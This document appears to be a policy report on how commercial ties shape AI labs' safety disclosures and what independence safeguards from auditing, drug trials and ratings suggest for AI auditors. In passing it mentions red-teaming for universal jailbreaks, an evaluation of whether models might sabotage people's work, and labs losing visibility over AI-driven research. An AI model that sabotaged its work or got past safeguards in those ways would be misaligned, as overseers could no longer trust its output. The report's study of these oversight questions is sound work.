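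Customers can also push a lab toward safety through ordinary commercial pressure. A bank that uses a model to answer its clients will suffer if the model invents figures or leaks personal data, and it can switch to another provider. Microsoft had a similar reason to fix Bing Chat, because the chatbot's strange answers appeared under Microsoft's name. These problems come to light quickly, so a lab that releases an unreliable model can expect to lose money soon afterward.

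Businesses also want safeguards that don't interfere with their work. Anthropic reported that a newer system for blocking dangerous requests added only about 1% to computing costs and rarely refused harmless questions. Testers had spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards for any dangerous request. Safeguards like this make it easier for a lab to protect the public, because customers would have a reason to want them weakened if they were expensive or often refused legitimate work.

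Customers mostly care about harm that would affect them. The bank gains little from a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, and may never ask whether the lab ran one. A customer can even think a safety restriction, or the developer's ability to add one, makes a model less reliable. In the Pentagon case, the majority of the appeals court accepted that the military could reasonably fear Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security tasks.

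## What labs disclose about safety and about their commercial ties

People outside a lab learn about a new model's risks mostly from documents the lab has written. To judge those documents, they need to know what the lab's tests found, and it helps to know which investors, suppliers and customers stood to gain from a favourable finding. AI laws now require labs to publish some safety findings, but a lab's duty to disclose its commercial ties comes almost entirely from securities law, which exists to protect investors.

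### What labs must disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws place most of their duties on companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a lab a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

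| Rule | What the lab publishes | What it tells only officials | Commercial ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Its safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | Serious incidents, and summaries of the risks from internal use | Not covered |
| RAISE Act | Its safety framework and similar information about new models | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | Main owners only, in a statement to a state office |
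| EU code | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where the risks call for them | The full framework and model reports, and serious incidents | Not covered |

None of these rules requires a lab to publish its cloud contracts, how much it depends on a few customers, or the fees it pays evaluators. A report under SB 53 would show that an outside evaluator took part, but not necessarily whether the lab paid for the work.

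California lets a lab redact trade secrets as well as details that could endanger public safety, cybersecurity or national security. The lab must say what kind of information it redacted and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself. It must also keep the original text for five years, so an investigator could check the stated reason later. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

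Securities law requires some disclosures that the AI laws don't. A company that offers shares to the public must describe its large shareholders and its dealings with them, and file its most important contracts. Most of the details of Anthropic's computing contracts became public this way. But accounting rules let a company report that a customer supplies more than 10% of its revenue without naming the customer, so investors could only guess who Anthropic's two largest customers were. OpenAI has published no comparable filing, so outsiders have to rely on announcements, its partners' accounts and evidence from lawsuits.

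### What developers publish and what outsiders find

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 developer reports published at model release with 183 post-release evaluation sources. It covered social effects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, but not catastrophic risks. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously than developers did.

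This is weaker evidence of selective reporting than the antidepressant studies, because nobody has a list of the tests that developers ran but didn't report. Some developers may not have run the missing tests at all. Outsiders can't fill every gap, since only the developer knows where its training data came from or what the model cost to build. Developers told the researchers that they often gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped win customers or comply with regulations. A large customer that asks for safety documentation may therefore lead a developer to publish more of it, at least on the subjects that customer cares about.

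*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores companies out of 100 for how much they disclose, not for how safe their models are. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect changes to the index, which added new questions and companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use their models after release.

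David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson was unusually well placed to know what the reports left out, but his general complaint about culture does not identify a finding that OpenAI suppressed or connect the problem to a commercial partner. OpenAI's reply is just as general, so outsiders can check little of either account.

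### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

Outsiders can hardly study how much AI is speeding up AI research without a lab's help. The answer matters for safety because a lab that uses its models to help build their successors may have less time to notice and fix problems between generations.

METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its November 2026 assessment, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would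 not have surprised them.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, that means Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, and would have been improving them about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution.

The public evidence for the doubling is mainly a combined score from many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark data alone therefore cannot show whether the pace rose slightly or nearly tripled, so readers have to rely heavily on evidence that METR saw but could not publish.

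Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvements, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR objected that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier research had found that people answer such surveys unreliably. Other researchers can examine each of these objections, but they have to trust METR's judgment about the redacted evidence it used in November.

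### The public and private versions of a risk report

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Doubling is the level set in Anthropic's safety policy. METR also read the private version, where, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and wrote that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

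The public sentence was accurate, but a reader could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3 or 1.5. Reports of drug trials have a similar wording problem. But Anthropic also left out the reassuring detail that it thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

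A commercial motive for the milder wording is possible but not obvious. Crossing the threshold creates extra work under Anthropic's policy, such as recording critical development activity and using AI to search it for security threats. But investors may welcome news that research is speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI. If that is right, a higher figure might have pleased investors but alarmed regulators.

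### Safety reasons and commercial reasons for secrecy

Anthropic has given more than one reason for withholding information. In October 2026, it wrote that some of the information could help malicious actors and that some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". It told METR that the November redactions were meant to avoid accelerating other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions on both commercial and acceleration grounds.

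A lab can sincerely have both commercial and safety reasons for redacting the same sentence. If it publishes a training method that halves the cost of building a model, it loses an advantage over its competitors, and they can build dangerous models sooner. A lab that cared only about profit would hide the method, and so would one that cared only about slowing the development of dangerous models. An outsider therefore can't infer the motive from the redaction alone. The motive is much clearer when a lab withholds instructions for making a weapon, because it gains little commercially from keeping them secret.

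One way to learn more is to see whether the lab will show the material to people who have no commercial use for it. In November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined in a letter of 4 December (White, 2026), calling the information "highly commercially sensitive" and repeating that it could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify.

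Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. The letter cannot establish that, since keeping research methods from rivals could also serve safety. But a confidential copy would address much of Anthropic's stated objection, because a committee does not train AI models and the main remaining risk would be a leak.

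Another test would be whether a lab's redactions mostly hide bad news. If a lab redacts to protect its image, the hidden evidence should be more alarming on average than the published evidence. That pattern is less likely if the lab redacts to protect its research methods. Outsiders cannot compare the two, but an evaluator who has read everything could report the result without revealing secrets.

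### How an evaluator can vouch for redactions

An evaluator can vouch for a redaction only if it has seen the full text and its contract lets it tell readers whether the missing part matters. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an early example of such access. Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work, and METR also obtained other nonpublic evidence.

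For its later work, METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Its assurances to readers have varied. In its study of four companies in early 2026, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. In its review of Anthropic's August report, it said only that it had described every important redaction. The November assessment came with a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

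A statement that the redactions do not matter is the most useful, because readers can then treat the published argument as essentially complete. If a statement instead describes important missing evidence, readers know where the argument has a gap but can't judge how good that evidence is.

An evaluator also cannot vouch for evidence it never received. Anthropic could decline individual requests during the November project. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. That division is particularly relevant here because computing power used for safety research cannot also be used to serve customers or train the next product. Anthropic may have had a good practical reason for dropping the check, but a redaction table cannot supply the missing result.

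When an evaluator vouches for a lab, readers have to trust the evaluator, so its own ties matter. METR disclosed several in November. It took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models for the project. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR made these disclosures voluntarily. The AI laws in the table above would not have required them, and disclosing a conflict does not by itself remove the bias.

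### Safety findings in a share filing

When Anthropic prepared to go public, it had to describe its risks to investors as well as to people worried about AI. Its description included the safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, which is roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace within one year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The threshold is met if Anthropic either observes such a pace or expects it.

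Zinner compared three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had happened. The 2 November amendment, which also disclosed the company's third-quarter loss, added that Anthropic had already failed to identify one in time and might "imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, announced that the company had met the threshold, based on expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models.

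Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's future progress. But someone who read only the system card would have missed the second statement, which was the more important news. Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so at least at first, a person who followed the company's safety publications could have known less than a careful investor.

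Companies have strong legal reasons to be careful in these filings. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares can sue over a material misstatement or omission in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If a company sold $50 billion of shares and a misstatement caused the price to fall 10% below the offer price, buyers could claim up to $5 billion, compared with California's maximum penalty of $1 million for one misleading safety statement.

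Investors have also sued companies for describing a problem as possible when it had already occurred. In 2021 a federal appeals court let such a case against Alphabet proceed. It concerned a security flaw that the company had allegedly discovered before warning investors about risks of that kind. A lawyer mindful of that ruling would advise the change Anthropic made, from saying that something might happen to saying that it had happened. The reason for the 10 November change is less clear. METR had published its assessment five days earlier, and Anthropic may also have had new internal evidence.

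Liability can make a company vague as well as candid. A specific forecast may turn out to be wrong, and the legal protection Congress gave companies' forecasts in 1995 does not cover initial public offerings. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its warning that it "may lose visibility" over parts of its research as AI does more of the work is striking but would be hard to prove wrong. Mowshowitz complains that the original filing mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly and made Anthropic sound as much as possible like a normal company.

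In this case, the threat of lawsuits probably did more to make Anthropic disclose that a problem existed than to make it explain how serious the problem was. The duty to disclose also covers only what matters to investors. Even a grave danger may not affect the share price enough to count as material if it falls mostly on people with no stake in the company. A company the size of Alphabet could reasonably decide that a safety finding at Google DeepMind mattered too little to its overall business to report to shareholders.

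## Which safeguards have worked in other fields

The best evidence for any safeguard against commercial influence comes from a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in India. Registering drug trials and having a public body inspect auditors also look useful, but the evidence is less certain because other things changed at the same time. Disclosure made advice worse in some careful experiments.

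### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly audits for highly polluting plants. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The court included familiar safeguards: a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. So many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

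For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. The test covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. The new rules applied to 233 plants chosen at random, and the other 240 kept the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. If the checks were independent of each other, an auditor who made ten visits had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of at least one recheck. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least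 accurate quarter earning 35,000.

Auditors under the old rules reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but when engineers rechecked the same plants, 59% of the readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

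In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were less likely to report that a plant was within the limits when they worked under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. That makes sense because the regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but usually did so when a plant exceeded one tenfold. The size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extreme readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11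 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues could not determine how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. Some parts might also not work on their own. An auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the numbers if nobody rechecked them, and plants would still want to hire lenient auditors if auditors were not randomly assigned.

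Two findings suggest that auditors responded both to the reward for accuracy and to the risk of exposure, though neither comes from a randomised comparison. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. At plants under the old rules, auditors became more accurate after engineers had rechecked their work at one such plant.

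The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and the engineers who check them might eventually collude. Pollution readings are also much easier to check than judgments about an AI model, because an engineer can repeat a reading cheaply within days.

Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now chooses the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the state's guidelines also require checks on auditors' accuracy. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that call for random assignment but leave the size and payment of fees to later guidelines. Those guidelines matter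 because the experiment is only weak evidence that random assignment works without the other changes.

### Registering trials in advance

Clinical trial registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing which results to report after they have seen the data. Before a trial produces results, the researchers enter its methods and main outcome in a public database. Anyone can then see if the results are never published or if the published article emphasises a different outcome. The main US database, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and in 2004 leading medical journals announced that they would publish only registered trials.

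Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

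The later trials also suggest how earlier researchers might have found more successes. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to call that the main outcome, they could have claimed success in between 48% and 56% of the later trials, depending on whether the twelve included the two that succeeded on their actual main outcome. That is close to the 57% success rate from before 2000.

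Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations:

- Later trials might have compared new treatments with effective drugs instead of placebos, but the share using a placebo hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after).
- Industry influence might have declined, but companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials.
- Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for any new treatment to show a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain part of the change.
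- The institute had become more closely involved in designing and running trials, so registration was not the only new control on researchers.

Registration and publication date changed together, so the study cannot separate their effects, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline. Their list also shows that 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when the register did not yet exist. Registration could have discouraged those researchers from switching outcomes when they wrote up their results, but it could not have shaped the trials' original design.

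A low success rate is also fairly normal for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 (28%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Compared with that, the rate before 2000 looks suspiciously high, but the rate afterwards looks low, so something besides honest reporting may have contributed to the fall.

The follow-up study of antidepressants by Turner and colleagues found more openness about failed trials and less exaggeration of the drugs' benefits. For the newer drugs, the published benefit exceeded the benefit in the FDA's files by 0.05 standard deviations, half the gap for older drugs.

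The data on individual trials support registration more directly. Fifteen of the 30 trials of newer antidepressants did not convince the FDA that the drug worked. Turner and colleagues give a registry number for eight of these, and all eight appeared in journals, two of them only in the misleading combined article on desvenlafaxine. Only one of the seven without a registry number was published. The numbers are small, and five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so one company's habits could account for most of the difference. Unregistered trials may also have been older, from a time when companies expected less scrutiny.

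Turner and colleagues think the new registration rules probably played a major role in improving reporting, but they point out that lawsuits and bad publicity over older antidepressants might have improved it anyway. The newer trials were also about three times as large, and a large trial may be harder to hide. Enforcement has been weak. A 2007 US law required companies to register trials and post basic results, but by the time of the study the government had failed to collect more than $5 billion in potential fines.

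Registration also does not require a journal to publish a disappointing result. More than 300 journals now offer Registered Reports, in which editors decide before a study begins whether to publish it, based on its question and methods. Few major medical journals offer them.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The Act introduced several safeguards for auditors at about the same time, so a general improvement in audits after 2002 would not show which safeguards worked. Of these, inspection by a public board has the best evidence.

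The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), ending more than 50 years of self-regulation by the profession. According to *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*, the board inspects a firm every year or every three years, depending on how many listed clients it has. A compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board, so an audit firm cannot punish a harsh inspection by taking its business elsewhere.

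The board is also supposed to inspect foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, but some governments refused to allow it. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) used those refusals to compare auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not. Auditors open to inspection issued going-concern warnings and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often. Their clients also manipulated profits less.

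The two groups showed no observable difference before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the inspected auditors had been better all along. The effect appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator. However, governments did not refuse access at random, and other changes in those countries might have affected audits. A larger number of warnings also does not prove that the warnings were correct.

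Other studies support Lamoreaux's conclusion. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies without US listings in 55 countries. These companies' audits improved after the board first inspected their auditors, even though the inspections did not cover these companies. This suggests that the audit firms changed their general practices, not just the files an inspector might read. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news once public oversight began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

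Inspections also seem to work by making firms fix specific faults. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, concluded that audits of companies' financial controls improved because inspected firms corrected deficiencies in their procedures. They explain that this improvement was not certain, because the PCAOB does not choose audits at random, so the faults it finds may be unusual, and because a firm that becomes stricter may have to charge more and risk losing clients.

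Inspectors also have to keep their plans secret. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, partly because senior staff had used leaked information about which of the firm's audits the board was about to inspect. A firm with that information can improve only the audits that inspectors will see.

The evidence for partner rotation is weaker. The Act requires the lead partner on an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years, in the hope that the new partner will notice what the last one missed or tolerated. Gipper, Hail and Leuz tested this with confidential PCAOB data in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*. According to CPA Practice Advisor, their sample covered 3,300 clients of the six largest US audit firms, with 2,385 mandatory partner changes between 2008 and 2014.

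The study found no evidence that audits got worse on average as a partner's term went on, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them. One reason may be that future lead partners often shadow the current one before taking over. The new partner also works for the same firm, which still wants to keep the client. But the rule applied to all these partners, so the study cannot show what would happen if a partner could stay for 20 years.

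The Act also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Evidence that consulting fees had biased auditors was already mixed, so it is hard to know how much the ban achieved. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) found no consistent link between companies later having to correct their accounts and the fees they paid their auditors for designing financial information systems or for internal audit work, two of the services that Congress banned. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditor had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor knew the business better, while fees for unspecified other services were associated with more corrections.

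Finally, the Act made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and overseeing the auditor. Research from before the Act suggests that this should help. *Audit Committee Composition and Auditor Reporting* (Carcello and Neal, 2000) found that auditors of companies in financial trouble were less likely to issue a going-concern warning when more of the audit committee had ties to the company. A later study by Carcello and Neal found that independent committees were better at protecting auditors from dismissal after such a warning.

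These are correlations, and they may arise because well-run companies choose both independent committees and strict auditors. Kim's research on boards showed that some companies met the new rules by appointing directors who were formally independent but socially close to the chief executive.

### Disclosure without other safeguards

Disclosure takes little effort and leaves the underlying conflict in place, which helps to explain its popularity. It relies on the recipient to correct for the bias. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar to test whether they could make this correction.

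One participant, the estimator, saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Another, the adviser, could examine the jar closely and suggest a value. Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed accurately, and others earned more if the estimator guessed high. Some of the estimators whose advisers were paid more for high guesses learned about that incentive.

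| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess by the estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | about $16 | about $14 |
| High guess, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High guess, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the estimator knew about their incentive. Estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough to cancel the extra exaggeration, so disclosure made their estimates less accurate and reduced their earnings. The advisers may have exaggerated more to offset the discount they expected, and they may also have felt less obliged to be honest with someone who had been warned.

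Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on people to follow the advice. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict but were more likely to follow it. Rejecting the advice could look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty. The pressure was weaker when someone else disclosed the conflict, and when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

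Disclosure rules can lead advisers to avoid conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. When advisers had to disclose conflicts, more of them avoided them so that they would have nothing to report, and their advice was less biased. This is probably the best argument for disclosure, but it applies only to ties that people can realistically give up.

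Outside laboratory experiments, disclosure may do little good or harm. Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial with about 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, a large US hospital, some of whom received letters about their doctors' payments from industry. The letters made patients better informed but had no detectable effect on their trust in the doctor or whether they kept their appointments. Patients who need treatment may have little use for the information, but a regulator or large investor could demand a second opinion or refuse to rely on the first.

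### Recusal on drug advisory committees

Recusal should work better than disclosure because someone who steps aside from a decision cannot bias the vote. Its benefit is hard to measure because nobody can observe how the same committee would have voted with different members. US law generally bars members of FDA advisory committees from taking part in matters in which they have a financial interest, but the agency can grant waivers.

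Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 meetings of FDA drug committees between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, yet only 1% of members stepped aside. When the researchers recounted the votes without the people who had conflicts, the margin in favour of the drug shrank at most meetings, but the majority decision never changed.

Recusal can change the outcome when a committee is closely divided. In February 2005, an FDA panel of 32 experts voted on whether the painkillers Bextra and Vioxx should be on the market despite their risks to the heart. The vote was 17 to 13 in favour of Bextra and 17 to 15 in favour of Vioxx. The New York Times reported that ten members had ties to the manufacturers, and that nine of them had supported each drug. Without the ten, the panel would have voted 12 to 8 against Bextra and 14 to 8 against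 Vioxx. They might have had good scientific reasons for supporting the drugs, but within weeks the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, and Vioxx never returned to the market.

Strict recusal can leave a committee short of expertise, especially when only a few specialists understand a drug and most of them have worked for its maker. One compromise is to let these specialists present evidence and answer questions but not vote, although they can still influence the members who do.

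### The plan to assign credit rating agencies

After the financial crisis of 2008, the US Senate backed a plan similar to the one Gujarat was testing. In May 2010 it voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senators Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican. A new board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with investors in the majority, would have chosen which agency gave the first rating to each new mortgage-backed or similar security. The issuer would still have paid for that rating and could have bought others, but it could not have shopped around for the first one.

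The plan changed in negotiations with the House of Representatives. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC was then to set up the Senate's system unless it decided that another would serve investors better, but the law set no deadline for doing so. SEC staff published the study in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place in May 2013. The SEC never issued a rule to assign agencies.

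Critics of the plan argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors might think the government endorsed an assigned rating. They also doubted that a board could judge the agencies fairly. This last objection is serious, because a board could not check a rating quickly, as Gujarat's engineers could check an auditor's work. The worry about guaranteed work is weaker, since a board could give more business to accurate agencies, much as the Gujarat experiment paid accurate auditors more.

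The plan also stalled because the rating agencies opposed it and the SEC, with no deadline, could keep studying the problem as memories of the crisis faded. Issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate most of their bonds.

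## Independence rules for AI auditors

Gujarat barred polluting plants from choosing and paying their own auditors, and the United States put the auditors of listed companies under a public inspector. Six large AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors, but so far neither protection is in place for these audits. Researchers and evaluators have written more detailed rules, but these remain voluntary.

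### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection. Each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

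The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

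The companies hire the auditors themselves, so the accord keeps the auditee-pays arrangement. The auditors report to the board committee, and neither the four layers nor the timetable includes a promise to publish what they find. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The promise to hire auditors may still have some force because it is public and specific enough that anyone can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is.

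The companies must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess, which is an odd order. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and some of them do business with one another. Google and SpaceX sell computing power to Anthropic, and Google owns part of Anthropic. All three could gain from standards that rarely delay a model.

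The auditor's job may also have become narrower. In September the companies agreed that an auditor would assess whether their controls worked. In December they agreed to hire one "to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Read literally, a company could meet the December commitment by paying a firm to test its models, even if the firm couldn't examine how executives decide to release them.

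Earlier voluntary commitments, which seven companies made to President Biden's administration in 2023, had the same weakness. Some involved outside oversight, but PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* reported that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

### Criticism from audit firms

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the signatories never defined who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An audit firm might help a lab design its safety controls and then approve them. Another might agree to an audit too narrow to cover the main risks, and customers might mistake its report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial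 ties before they start, explain their methods and accept independent reviews of their work.

Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN similarly argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible audit market protects the public and stops careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Both critics have a commercial interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and a rule requiring accreditation would favour firms that already have it over small non-profits such as METR. Readers can easily check the gaps they describe against the companies' own commitments, so they need not take the critics' word for them. The critics' preference for accreditation deserves more caution, because a firm can have excellent procedures but little experience with advanced models. Desai accepts that auditors need technical experts as well as assurance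 professionals.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published eight months before the accord, contains the fullest set of proposed rules. Several of its 48 authors work for organisations that could win business or influence from AI audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

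| Level | Length and access | Main independence rules | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and a little internal information | Standard disclosure of conflicts of interest | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; internal records, staff interviews and a partial view of how systems work | Cooling-off periods, varied sources of income and disclosed contract terms | $1 million or more |
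| AAL-3 (high) | Years; full access to models and authority to examine any concern | Payment from a source other than the audited company | Several million dollars a year |
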